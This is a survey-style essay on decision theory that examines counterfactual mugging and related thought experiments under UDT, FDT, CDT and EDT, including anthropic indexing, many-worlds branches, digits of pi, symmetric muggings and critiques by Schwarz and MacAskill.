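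Humanity has a 0.5 chance of survival whatever you do, but your policy affects where you get the button. If you are someone who presses, you will usually get it in a world where humanity survived, and if you aren't, you will usually get it in a world where humanity died out. An agent that counts only the worlds where it has the button will give up 1 unit to have it in the better world, even though this just means that extinction mostly happens in worlds the agent ignores.

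An altruist like Ann, who ignores only worlds that never contain her, would not press in this version. She wakes up in 2100 in all four rows, so she counts them all and agrees with UDT. Fallenstein tested a much narrower index, which leaves out any world that lacks the version of you making the decision, even if that world contains someone who was exactly like you until Omega didn't hand her a button. For Ann to face the same problem, Omega would have to create her from nothing, and only when it gives her the button. The rows without a button would then be worlds without Ann, and she would value pressing at 494.5 and not pressing at 5.

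### Replies to the button case

One commenter thought that pressing was still right, at least for anyone who takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Another replied that the cases differ because committing in advance to taking only the closed box leads the predictor to put $1 million in it, while committing to pressing makes nobody more likely to survive.

Naive updating also depends on treating your own choice as evidence. A CDT agent that updated on having the button would assign some probability to humanity having survived. It would reason that pressing can't change this probability and costs 1 unit, so it would not press. The case therefore counts against updating when an agent combines it with evidential reasoning, a combination that some later defended, as in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*.

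Fallenstein also considered changing how an agent updates, so that it discards a world only if it would be absent from that world under every policy. The worlds in the button case are the four combinations of survival or extinction with a correct or mistaken prediction. In each, one of the two policies gets you the button, so you would discard nothing and choose as UDT does. Fallenstein thought this repair ad hoc because the result can depend on which actions you list as possible. Suppose in some world Omega creates you only if it predicts that you will smash the button. You count that world if smashing is on your list and discard it otherwise, even though you would never smash the button.

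### The value of not existing

Fallenstein's other objection to the index is that adding the same number to every utility can change the agent's choice. Utility functions normally have no natural zero point, so adding a number to all of them makes no difference to what an agent should do, just as switching from Celsius to Kelvin adds about 273 to every temperature but doesn't change which of two days was warmer.

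Suppose Omega creates you if and only if it predicts that you will press a button, and it is again wrong 1% of the time. The world has utility 5 whether or not you exist, but pressing the button lowers this by 1. The table compares the rules in this case, first with these utilities and then with 8 subtracted from each.

| Rule | Press / don't press, original utilities | Press / don't press, all utilities lowered by 8 |
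|---|---|---|
| UDT | 4.01 / 5 | −3.99 / −3 |
| Naive updating | 4 / 5 | −4 / −3 |
| Ignoring worlds without you | 3.96 / 0.05 | −3.96 / −0.03 |

An agent using UDT or naive updating refuses to press in both columns. An agent that ignores worlds where it doesn't exist presses with the original utilities but refuses with the lowered ones. This agent has a 99% chance of existing if it presses and a 1% chance if it doesn't, so subtracting 8 from the utilities lowers the indexed value of pressing by 7.92 and that of not pressing by only 0.08. In the earlier button case, where the chance of getting the button is 0.5 either way, subtracting 8 wouldn't change the decision.

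This matters to anyone who uses the index to represent ordinary updating. Under naive updating, the probabilities add up to 1 for each policy, so subtracting the 8 lowers both options equally. Updating doesn't require a value for not existing, but the index does, and sets it at 0. Fallenstein could get such a value from intuitions about what people want, but not from intuitions about how they should learn from evidence.

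An agent that really has these values can reply that its zero point isn't arbitrary, because it marks how good a world must be before the agent would rather exist in it than not. But that is an odd standard for an altruist. Suppose an altruist gives a world with a famine a value of −1,000. If her policy ensured that she never existed in that world, its value to her would rise to 0, even though just as many people would starve.

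Fallenstein did not think this made such values irrational. An agent that truly had them should press the button in the first case, and would be following UDT by doing so, because the index would be part of its utility function. Likewise, someone who doesn't care whether humanity has a good future without her should choose rescue in the mugging with the biased coin. Fallenstein objected that these preferences are bizarre and that readers tempted by the index don't actually have them.

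### Caring less about other worlds

Wei Dai accepted that complete indifference to worlds without oneself was implausible, but he wasn't ready to be fully updateless. In the discussion of *SUDT*, he suggested that the selfishness that divides an egoist's copies also makes many people want to refuse to pay Omega. He argued that we can't be sure UDT handles the mugging correctly until we know whether selfishness is a mistake.

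Dai therefore asked about positions in between. An agent might still care about worlds it isn't in, but less than about its own. Or its utility function might have two parts, an updateless one for other people and one for itself that changes as it makes observations.

For the first of these, let d be the weight that the agent, having seen tails, gives to a dollar in the heads world compared with a dollar in its own. With a fair coin, it pays Omega when

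0.5 × d × prize > 0.5 × cost, or simply d × prize > cost.

With a prize of $10,000 and a cost of $100, an agent with partial concern pays if d is above 0.01. Dai's example changed the prize to $101. A fully updateless agent still pays, because the policy is worth 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 100 = $0.50, but an agent with partial concern pays only if d is above about 0.99. Paying in the standard mugging is poor evidence that someone is updateless, because she may care very little about the other world and still pay.

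If the agent starts to discount the heads world only after seeing tails, it can still conflict with its earlier self. At d = 0.5, it pays for any prize above $200, as it would have wanted to before the toss. For a prize of $150, the policy of paying is worth $25 before the toss, so the agent would spend up to that much on a contract binding it to pay. But after tails, the prize counts as only $75, so the agent refuses.

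An agent with a two-part utility function can avoid this conflict when the prize would go to other people. Suppose it values a dollar for a hospital at 5 cents of its own money. A $10,000 donation in the heads world is then worth $500 to it, both before and after the toss, so it pays the $100. If the agent itself would have won the $10,000, whether it pays depends on how much weight it gives the winner after tails. If it gives the winner the same weight as any other person, d is 0.05 and it pays. If the winner falls under neither part of its utility function, d is 0 and it refuses, although it would still pay Omega if the prize went to the hospital.

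## When the other outcome is also real: quantum coins, large universes and digits of pi

An altruist who cares only about the actual world refuses to pay Omega after tails because nobody in the actual world gets the $10,000. This assumes that only one outcome of the toss is actual, which could be false for two reasons. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which began with Hugh Everett in 1957, a measurement with several possible results has all of them, each in its own branch of a single universe. A large enough universe, with or without branches, also contains people almost exactly like the agent, some of whom win the toss. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, the other result occurs nowhere.

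Here, "actual" means everything that physically exists, whether or not the agent can ever reach it. Unlike Lewis's possible worlds, quantum branches share a past with the agent, and distant regions of the universe are in the same space as she is.

### A quantum coin

Suppose Omega uses a quantum measurement that gives heads and tails equal weight. The agent and Omega both branch. Omega asks for the $100 in the tails branch and decides in the heads branch whether to pay the $10,000.

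An altruist who sees tails learns which branch she is in, but this doesn't rule out the heads branch, because both branches were certain to exist. Even if she updates in the usual way, the policy of paying is still worth $4,950 to her. The weights of 0.5 now measure how much each branch counts.

She also has to think her choice bears on what happens in the heads branch. Handing over $100 causes nothing there, so a CDT altruist keeps the money. An EDT altruist pays, because paying is evidence that Omega predicted it in the heads branch. In a single world, she would refuse, since there would be nobody for Omega to have paid.

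Omega cannot look into the other branch, so it has to predict her choice from what the two branches share, such as her character before the split. The prediction need not be very accurate. If it is correct with probability r, paying raises the amount she can expect to receive in the heads branch from $10,000 × (1 − r) to $10,000 × r. If the two branches have equal weight, this gain exceeds the $100 she pays when r is above 0.505.

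An egoist who cares only about her own branch loses $100 by paying and gains nothing, so she refuses. Before the toss, she may have cared about both branches. Greaves (2003) argued in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that people's reasons to care about a single future self are equally reasons to care about every future self they will branch into. An egoist who accepts this would commit, before the toss, to paying. If she stops caring about the winner afterwards, she disagrees with her earlier self, as in the copying example. If she still cares about everyone who was once the same person as her, she pays, and a real person in the other branch gets the $10,000.

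Price (2008) pointed out in *Decisions, Decisions* that decision theory requires an agent to care about outcomes but doesn't require the agent to experience them, so it doesn't settle which kind of egoist to be.

### How much each branch counts

The $4,950 figure depends on the weights of the branches. Quantum mechanics assigns each branch a number called its amplitude, and the Born rule treats the square of the amplitude's size as a probability. Greaves proposed that people should care about their future branches in proportion to these squares. If an altruist extends this to everyone in a branch, and heads has a weight of 0.01, paying is worth 0.01 × 10,000 − 0.99 × 100 = $1. She refuses if the weight of heads is below 1/101, so she would refuse in Nesov's original case, where the coin falls the same way in nearly all branches by weight.

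Counting every branch equally would give $4,950 whatever the amplitudes, but Greaves noted that the number of branches isn't well defined on the version of many-worlds she defended. David Deutsch and David Wallace tried to derive the Born weights from axioms of rational choice. Greaves came to think that people should accept the weights without such a proof. Price objected that branching lets agents have preferences about how things go across all the branches together, so a rational agent might not simply add up weighted values.

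In *One world versus many*, Kent (2009) discussed an agent of this sort, a "future self elitist" who cares about his best future self. He would pay Omega, because paying gives his best future self $10,000. Someone who cared most about the worst-off branch would refuse, because paying leaves that branch $100 poorer. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) raises a different objection to the derivations. To show that a principle of rationality makes success more probable, its defenders need a notion of probability, which is what they are trying to derive. An altruist can avoid this difficulty by treating her weights as measures of how much she cares about each branch, but then she has to defend them as values.

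### Near-copies in a large universe

If the universe is large enough, the other outcome of an ordinary coin toss is also real somewhere. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, used "multiverse" for any universe with enough agents, including one that is merely infinite in space. He began with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose, without communicating, between gaining $5 and giving each of the others $2. They get $5 each if they all take the money and $38 each if they all give. No player's choice affects the others', but a player who gives has evidence that the others will give too, because they think like her.

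Oesterheld argued that agents in distant parts of a multiverse are in a similar position to the players in Hofstadter's game, provided that they care about what happens far away. The players can be complete egoists because they receive the others' gifts themselves, whereas agents receive nothing from regions too distant to interact with. In one of his examples, an agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it by 1 more unit, or do 100 units of good by the standards of agents elsewhere who value other things, such as art. If she helps with art, it becomes more likely that art lovers elsewhere will relieve suffering in their own regions. This gives her a reason to do so only if she cares about suffering in those regions.

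In the mugging, the near-copies share the agent's values, so they have nothing to trade, but the altruist's concern still has to reach them. Suppose 1,000 near-copies, including the agent, each meet an Omega, and 500 of them see tails. If all 1,000 are the kind that pays, their total gain is

500 × 10,000 − 500 × 100 = $4.95 million.

If none of them is a payer, the total is zero. An altruist who has seen tails therefore wants them all to be payers, and her own choice is evidence about whether they are.

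The evidence can be weak. Suppose her paying raises the probability that each of the others is a payer by c. Paying is then worth

c × (500 × 10,000 − 499 × 100) − 100 = 4,950,100c − 100,

which is positive once c is above about 0.00002. A CDT altruist ignores c, because she can't cause anyone else to be a payer, so she refuses.

This argument requires Omegas elsewhere. If the only Omega in the universe visits this agent and the coin comes up tails, nobody gets $10,000 and the altruist should refuse. Distant regions may also contain versions of No-mega, who pays people who would refuse Omega. The earlier calculation then uses numbers of people instead of prior probabilities, and refusing does more good if more than about a third of the near-copies meet No-mega. In an infinite universe, the totals may be infinite whatever anyone does, so the altruist would need another way to compare outcomes,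 such as an average per region.

An egoist who cares only about the person at her own place in the universe refuses to pay. An egoist who would pay in the quantum case because she and the winner were once the same person also refuses, since the distant winners have pasts just like hers but were never her. Only an egoist who counts sufficiently similar people as herself, wherever they come from, has a selfish reason to pay.

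### Should the choice depend on physics?

It may seem absurd for physics to affect whether someone who knows the coin came up tails should hand over $100. A commenter on *Quantum versus logical bombs* thought something had gone terribly wrong if ethical decisions depended on how we interpret quantum mechanics.

The post describes a machine that will destroy all life unless the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is 0. For €5, you can replace this trigger with a quantum one that spares a tenth of the branches by weight. If there is only one world, life has a 10% chance of surviving with either trigger, so the €5 is wasted. If many-worlds is true, the quantum trigger guarantees that life survives in some branches. Strict total utilitarians won't pay even then, because they value saving a tenth of the branches for certain the same as a 10% chance of saving them all. People who mind total extinction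 more than ten times as much as losing a tenth of the branches might pay. For example, someone who values survival by the square root of the surviving share values the quantum trigger at about 0.32 and the original at 0.1.

Another commenter asked whether it would be wrong to care about a colony ship that was about to travel too far away to be observed again from here. The objector replied that we have evidence that the colonists will go on existing, but none that other branches do. He argued that two theories with the same testable predictions are versions of the same theory, and that a choice shouldn't depend on which version one uses.

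But the predictions are not all the same. Many-worlds allows objects of any size to be in a superposition of states, while theories on which superpositions collapse set a limit. Greaves likewise noted that experiments could in principle tell some of the rival interpretations apart. (The objection is harder to answer for Bohmian mechanics, which adds particles with definite positions and seems to make the same predictions as many-worlds.)

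Many-worlds also leaves most decisions unchanged. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* discusses an experiment in which a quantum measurement determines whether a device kills the experimenter. Sean Carroll, David Papineau and Wallace hold that her situation is analogous to that of someone in a single world governed by chance. Before the toss in the mugging, the altruist likewise values a policy of paying at $4,950 on either theory. After tails, paying costs $100 in a single world but is still worth $4,950 across the branches. This difference doesn't arise in ordinary choices, because they lack the link between outcomes that Omega's prediction creates.

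So the altruist's choice can change while her values stay the same, because the theories differ on whether there is anybody for her to help. Kent, crediting Price, made a related point about the elitist. One can accept the elitist's strategy if there are many worlds but reject it if there is only one, because his best possible future self is certain to be actual only if there are many.

An altruist who is unsure can weigh the theories. Suppose she gives many-worlds a probability of m, which seeing tails doesn't change, and counts all the branches together as equal to one single world. Paying is worth

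m × 4,950 − (1 − m) × 100,

which is positive if m is above about 0.02. At the usual stakes, she should pay unless she is nearly certain that there is only one world. If Omega's prize were $101, she would need to be more than 99.5% confident in many-worlds.

Changing which worlds the agent cares about can make its choice independent of physics. Under either theory, a UDT agent that values heads and tails equally, whether or not both are actual, pays, while an agent that cares only about its own branch refuses. The objection therefore doesn't favour refusing over paying.

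### A digit of pi

In 2009, Nesov proposed a version of the mugging that uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. An even digit replaces tails, and an odd digit replaces heads. The digit is 8 in every branch and every region of space. An egoist and an altruist who count only what is actual both refuse to pay once they know this.

The altruist's refusal assumes that every Omega uses the same digit. Nesov noted that one can treat the position of the digit as the random element, which makes the case just like a coin toss. If Omegas elsewhere use digits at other positions, about half of the near-copies win, and the altruist has the same reason to pay as with ordinary coins in a large universe.

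The table shows what agents choose if they have seen the losing result, care only about what is actual, and treat their choices as evidence about the other payments.

| | Quantum coin, many-worlds | Ordinary coins, large universe | Same digit of pi everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Egoist who counts everyone who was once the same person as her | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
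| Egoist attached to her own branch and place | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

It is also less clear what Omega predicts in this version. Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega has to predict whether the agent would pay if it were even. One participant in the 2009 discussions thought that an agent able to calculate the digit could safely refuse whenever it came out even, because if the digit were odd, Omega's simulation of the agent would find that it was odd and so would not refuse. Nesov replied that Omega replaces the step that calculates the digit with the answer "even" and sees what the rest of the program does. An agent that refuses on finding an even digit would then get nothing when the digit is odd.

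Commenters doubted that this surgery has a unique result. One asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega's question were about the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how Omega would work out what happens if 0 is odd. That commenter concluded that the answer depends on Omega's programming. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* thought the problem was undefined for an agent that checks the digit, because if the digit is odd, the agent would find that out. If the agent can't check, Omega can tell the simulated agent that the digit is even.

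*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying even when the answer is obvious. An AI that can't calculate the millionth digit of pi has to write a program, P, that can, and Omega will mug P. Deciding whether P should pay is equivalent to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should take the bet, so it writes P to pay, even if P finds it as obvious that the digit is even as that 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written after a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the same contrast between a "stupid" agent that can't compute the result, and should pay, and a "smart" one that can.

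An altruist who cares about whichever world is actual would also make P a payer, since for all she knows the digit is odd. If she then learns that it is even, she wishes she had made P refuse. A UDT agent doesn't regret the choice, but only because it still gives weight to the digit being odd, which is impossible. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* stipulates that the agent cares equally about the two worlds when the coin is physical, and calls the logical version trickier. An altruist can defend equal weights for a quantum coin by pointing to the people in both branches, but she can't do so for the 10,000th digit of pi, because no one lives in a world where it is odd.

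### The same digit every week

Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, imagined that Omega returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which its simulation of the agent handed over $100. Judged by the prior, the bargain is as good in the hundredth week as in the first, so a UDT agent always pays. After 100 weeks it has given Omega $10,000. Demski suspected that many readers would feel foolish by then, and he asked those who didn't to imagine a digit of pi in place of the coin.

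Some commenters were not persuaded. One saw no difference between this and a single mugging with a recurring payment. Another would keep paying forever in the coin case but leaned towards never paying in the digit case, because a universe with a different digit of pi would conflict with other things we know.

Demski used the case to argue that UDT can conflict with learning. A real agent has to learn what problem it faces, so it must start with a broad prior, which will include strange possibilities. One of Demski's examples is Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy elsewhere is to update. Like No-mega, the lizards can make a UDT agent refuse every mugging on Earth, even after it learns that it is on Earth.

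A commenter objected that an updating agent can have the same trouble if it starts out convinced that a god will reward it after death for not eating apples. Demski answered that evidence can lower an updating agent's probability for such a god, whereas for UDT only the prior probability matters.

He considered a condition called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent follows UDT using the beliefs it would have had at some earlier time n(t). Because n(t) grows without limit, the agent eventually updates on every fact. Suppose it always uses beliefs that are 52 weeks old. It pays Omega for 52 weeks, a total of $5,200, and then stops. But if Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent pays every time it loses, because its year-old beliefs never include the latest toss.

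The obvious objection is that this agent isn't reflectively consistent, because before the toss it would prefer to bind itself to pay for ever. Demski replied that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would keep its own decision procedure either, and that one with a broad prior might well notice its learning problem and change. He also questioned whether an agent should trust its prior so completely while still working out what that prior should be. He did not firmly endorse Eventual Learning. One commenter thought that every rule faces the same tradeoff, since for any particular fact an agent either updates on it and loses the benefits of coordination, or ignores it and loses the benefits of knowing it.

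Demski also sketched a compromise, based on a suggestion from Scott Garrabrant and another researcher, that treats the choice as a bargain between the possible outcomes. Suppose the agent has $500, Omega will come five times, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two cases.

| Times it pays | Wealth if it won the toss | Wealth if it lost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
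| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

It pays twice and then refuses. Demski acknowledged that the losing side gains nothing from this bargain and so would agree to it only as part of a larger one.

If Omega uses a digit of pi, an altruist who cares only about what is actual refuses to pay in the first week, as soon as she knows the digit, so she never has to decide when to stop. But if Omega uses a quantum coin and many-worlds is true, she has no reason to stop, because her hundredth payment goes with another $10,000 for real people in the other branch, just as her first did. Eventual Learning would not change her mind if she treats her choices as evidence, because she learns only which branch she is in when she updates on tails.

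## Can indifference to counterfactual selves be shown to lose? 2018 to 2020

Someone who has seen tails and cares only about the actual world can accept UDT's calculations and still keep her $100. In December 2019, Chris Leong asked on LessWrong whether any argument could change her mind. The usual answer is that agents who pay Omega do better on average. Leong objected that this average includes the heads world, which she knows she isn't in. Whether she should give that world any weight is what's in dispute, so only people who already give it some will find the average persuasive. Leong himself leaned towards paying, but he wanted a reason that didn't presuppose concern for counterfactual selves.

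The common reasons for paying did not satisfy Leong. The person asked to pay would have committed to paying if she had known about the arrangement in time, but she didn't know and didn't commit. People who act as if they had committed to taking one box in Newcomb's problem find the million there, whereas in the mugging, people who act as if they had never committed keep their $100. Yudkowsky had defended taking one box with the slogan that rational agents should win, and Leong thought the slogan, if anything, favoured refusing to pay.

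Leong was also unpersuaded by an appeal to uncertainty. If there is a 1 in 50 chance that refusing is a mistake, one might value paying at 0.02 × 4,950 − 0.98 × 100 = $1, just enough to justify it. Leong thought this was good advice for anyone who actually met Omega, but it doesn't explain why refusing would be a mistake. He also asked why anyone should care directly about counterfactual selves, since they aren't real. We can imagine an agent that likes being hit on the head with a hammer, so we can surely imagine one that doesn't care how it would have fared if the coin had landed heads.

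### Thinking ahead and staying consistent

One commenter answered that people who discuss the mugging haven't yet lost the toss, and that they work out a decision theory to guide what they do later. Both outcomes are still possible for them, so they should favour ways of deciding that lead them to pay. An EDT agent could instead ask what is best in each situation once it has arisen, and would conclude that it should keep using EDT. But the commenter pointed out that any theory can endorse itself in this way.

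Leong accepted this for future muggings, but he was asking about a mugging already under way when the agent first hears of it. The commenter thought that refusing a few of those did little harm, provided that the agent eventually started paying, and compared the early refusals to mistakes made while learning. Leong replied that this would allow an agent that meets Omega only once to refuse.

The commenter also appealed to consistency, arguing that if your preferences stay the same, learning something you had already allowed for should not change what you think you should do in that case. For example, nobody should plan to go to the grocery store even if it is closed, and then go home when they learn that it is closed. An updating agent does something similar when it wants its later self to pay after tails but then refuses to pay once the coin lands tails. An agent with a shifting index can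 reply that its preferences did change. The commenter answered that such an agent should at least regret the change and wish it could modify itself.

Leong agreed that the inconsistency counted against updating but did not find it conclusive. He thought it might be reason enough to pay $100, though perhaps not to undergo torture. He asked the commenter to suppose that Omega wanted to cut off someone's hand and would have saved that person's life if the coin had landed the other way. The commenter compared this to giving up a hand to save someone who would have taken the same risk for you. Many people would make that sacrifice, but the person they save is real, so an agent indifferent to counterfactual selves could make it too.

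### A mugging on both sides of the coin

A few days later, Leong posted a case he found much more persuasive, called the symmetric mugging or the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Another LessWrong user had thought of it independently. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin and tells the agent the result. Whichever way it lands, Omega asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have handed over $100 on the other result.

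| Policy | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

A UDT agent pays whether the coin lands heads or tails, and gets $9,900. A CDT agent that has seen heads reasons that paying $100 can't change what it would have done after tails, or what Omega has predicted about that. Paying would cost it $100 whatever Omega predicted, so it refuses. It would refuse after tails for the same reason, so it gets nothing. Unlike a refusal in the original mugging, this costs the agent $9,900 in the actual world however the coin lands, so an agent that values only the actual world does worse by its own standard.

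Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies rather than individual acts, but the table shows that this alone is not enough. Suppose an agent compares all four policies but, having seen heads, counts only the heads column. The best policy by that column is to pay only after tails, so the agent refuses. If the coin lands tails, the same agent counts only the tails column, prefers to pay only after heads, and again refuses. It ends up with nothing. To get the $9,900, it must either keep counting both columns or treat its two choices as linked, so that only the first and last rows remain to compare.

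An agent with a fixed index, which has only ever valued the heads world, refuses after heads and pays after tails. It gets $10,000 in the heads world, more than a UDT agent with ordinary values gets there. The symmetric mugging is therefore a problem for agents that shift their concern to whichever world they learn is actual, but not for every agent that cares about only one of the two worlds.

### Paying without being updateless

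A commenter on Leong's post denied that the case involved concern for counterfactual selves, arguing that an agent that pays after heads has good reason to think it would also have paid after tails, and that Omega rewards it for that in the actual world. The commenter compared this to playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself, with your room painted green and the copy's painted blue. The colours distinguish the players but don't affect what they choose. The result of the coin toss may be equally irrelevant to whether the agent pays.

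An EDT agent can reason this way after updating on the coin. If c is how much its paying raises the probability that it would have paid on the other side, then paying is worth

c × 10,000 − 100,

which is positive if c is above 0.01. The agent can be a complete egoist and give no weight to any world but its own.

Leong had argued against a principle that supports refusing to pay in the original mugging. Under this principle, any fact an agent knows before it decides must be true in every possibility it considers. The commenter thought the principle failed to distinguish facts that depend on the decision from facts that don't. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the traveller knows in town that the driver rescued her, but he did so only because she is someone who pays. But in the original mugging, the coin would have come up tails whatever the agent was going to choose.

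Leong came to agree, and proposed a repair. Omega could ask for $100 after heads but $200 after tails, so that a consistent agent would not have to give both requests the same answer. This weakens the evidence that each choice gives about the other, but may not remove it. After tails, an EDT agent still pays if c is above 0.02, and a person who would hand over $100 for a likely $10,000 would probably hand over $200 as well. An updating EDT agent refuses only if the two choices are nearly independent. An agent that treats its choices as independent when Omega's prize depends on both does badly because of its beliefs or its decision theory, not because of its indifference to other worlds.

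Another commenter noticed that the case depends on how Omega imagines the other result. If Omega imagines the coin suddenly spinning in a way that breaks the laws of physics, an agent watching the toss could tell whether it was in Omega's imagined version, pay only there, and collect the full $10,000 in reality. Leong responded by having Omega toss the coin out of sight.

### From two muggings back to one

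The symmetric mugging consists of two ordinary muggings on a single coin, with the roles of heads and tails reversed in the second. Each has an expected value of $4,950 under the prior, and each costs the agent $100 in one world. An agent that accepts both comes out ahead however the coin lands, because the $100 she loses in each world is much less than the prize she wins there from the other mugging. If Omega offers only one of them, an agent who pays is $100 poorer in the world where she loses.

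In the terms of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, the symmetric mugging is all-upside, like Parfit's Hitchhiker, because whoever pays also benefits, while the original is mixed-upside. Demski's own example of an all-upside case is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can simulate the predictor. If the agent uses the result to justify taking both boxes, the predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty. Demski called claims about expected gains in mixed-upside cases "quite subjective", since they depend entirely on the prior. Paying in the original mugging is the better policy only if the prior gives heads enough weight, whereas in the symmetric mugging, paying on both sides beats refusing on both under any prior.

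A theory can therefore recommend paying in one case and refusing in the other. Demski noted that some decision theories get the all-upside cases right without paying in the mixed-upside ones, and thought it might be best to use a separate mechanism for each. Leong had dismissed this kind of position as an unprincipled fudge. But an EDT agent that cares only about the actual world needs no special exception for the symmetric case, because it pays when paying is good news about the actual world and refuses otherwise.

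The user who had thought of the case independently also tried to show that refusing to pay loses in the original mugging. Suppose the agent can bet on Omega's coin beforehand at even odds. An agent that will pay Omega bets $5,050 on tails. If the coin lands heads, it loses the bet and receives $10,000. If the coin lands tails, it wins the bet and pays $100. Either way it is $4,950 better off. An agent that refuses Omega can't gain in both cases by betting, because whatever it wins on one outcome it loses on the other.

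Leong objected that in the original mugging the agent doesn't know about the arrangement before the toss, and if it did, it could commit to paying. The bet also gives the agent no new reason to pay. After tails, the agent has won $5,050 and would still be $100 richer if it refused to pay. The bet only makes the gain certain for an agent that is already going to pay.

Repetition has a similar effect. An agent that faces ten separate muggings and always pays ends up poorer only if all ten coins come up tails, which has a probability of 1/1,024. If at least one comes up heads, it gains at least $9,100. Before a long series of muggings, an agent that cares only about the actual world therefore has a strong reason to become one that always pays. After losing the last toss, though, it is back in the position Leong asked about.

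### Different values instead of a different theory

While Leong was looking for an argument that would persuade people who didn't share the concerns behind UDT, academic philosophers were criticising a close relative of the theory. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. If a predictor computes the same function, the agent reasons as though its choice also determined the prediction. The theory reached a philosophy journal in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), by Levinstein and Soares.

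Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explained why he thought functional decision theory (FDT) was wrong and why, as a referee, he had recommended major revisions to an earlier submission. In one of his cases, a blackmailer who predicts people very well threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thought this advice insane, because you are already being blackmailed and no choice you make will change that.

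A defender who commented in 2022 answered that FDT would recommend paying a small demand if the blackmailer were fallible enough. Suppose the demand is $1, ruin costs $100,000, and the blackmailer approaches people she expects to pay but misjudges a fraction e of everyone. Refusing then costs an average of e × $100,000, and paying costs an average of (1 − e) × $1, so refusing is better only if e is below 1/100,001. The defender was right that the error rate matters, but Schwarz needed only a possible blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, and 

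such a blackmailer is possible. Refusing her ruins the victim in the actual world, while the policy of refusing mostly benefits the victim in other worlds, so this is a mixed-upside case.

Schwarz granted that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT. But he pointed out that a designer could get much the same benefits from a CDT agent by changing what it values. For example, two clones must separately decide whether to confess to a crime. They get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. But if she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she compares their total years. If the clone stays silent, the total is 2 if she stays silent too and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 either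 way. She therefore has nothing to gain by confessing. Similarly, a CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer.

The claim is that other values could produce the same advantages, not that FDT changes an agent's values. Schwarz admitted that his caring CDT agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thought such situations practically never arise.

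The defender objected that this abandons the distinction between goals and strategies, and with it any standard for judging decision theories. He treated thought experiments as software tests, in which one fixes the payoffs, runs each theory and sees which scores highest. Another critic complained that the changes were ad hoc, since one agent needs sympathy and the other needs pride. The critic added that a chess program doesn't win by redefining the opening position as a victory. Schwarz replied that he meant to change the problem, because an agent built to care about others and its own integrity will often do better for itself than an egoist. He also asked who decides what counts as passing the defender's tests.

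In the muggings, sympathy would not be enough to make a CDT agent pay. Even if it cares as much about the winner in the other world as about itself, it refuses, because handing over $100 doesn't cause Omega to pay anyone. It would have to value the act of paying for its own sake at more than $100, much as the proud victim values defiance. An agent with this preference gets $9,900 on either side of the symmetric mugging. But like the agent that values following a rule, it will refuse once Omega asks for more than the value it places on paying.

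Schwarz also devised a case called Procreation, in which you are deciding whether to have a child. Having one would make you miserable, but you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might never have been born. Suppose a happy childless life is worth 10, a miserable one 8 and never existing 0, and there is a probability q that your father's choice would have matched yours. Having the child is worth 8 and not having it is worth 10 × (1 − q), so FDT recommends having it if q is above 0.2. A CDT agent takes its existence as given and lives happily without children. One commenter thought the comparison unfair, because refusing carries a risk of never existing for the FDT agent but not for the CDT agent. Someone who cares only about the actual world will find that risk irrelevant, since she has already been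 born in it.

### Certain losses

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argued that any decision theory should respect Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain of its situation and of what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility. FDT violates this principle in a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because she predicted that you would take Right. You are the only person left in the universe, and no one will ever predict your choices again.

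FDT tells you to take Left. Under the prior, a policy of taking Left saves $100 almost every time and kills you with probability 10<sup>−24</sup>, so it is the better policy unless that death is worse than losing $10<sup>26</sup>. MacAskill thought that no one should burn to death on these grounds. He noted that Yudkowsky and Soares judge an agent partly by how it does in worlds where it observes something different, and he did not find this compelling. His objection is close to Leong's complaint about averages.

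MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs also treats the two muggings differently. In the original, paying after tails is a certain loss, so the principle requires the agent to refuse. In the symmetric mugging, the agent knows how the coin landed but not whether Omega will give it $10,000, so the principle doesn't apply. An agent can therefore accept the principle, care only about the actual world and still collect the $9,900.

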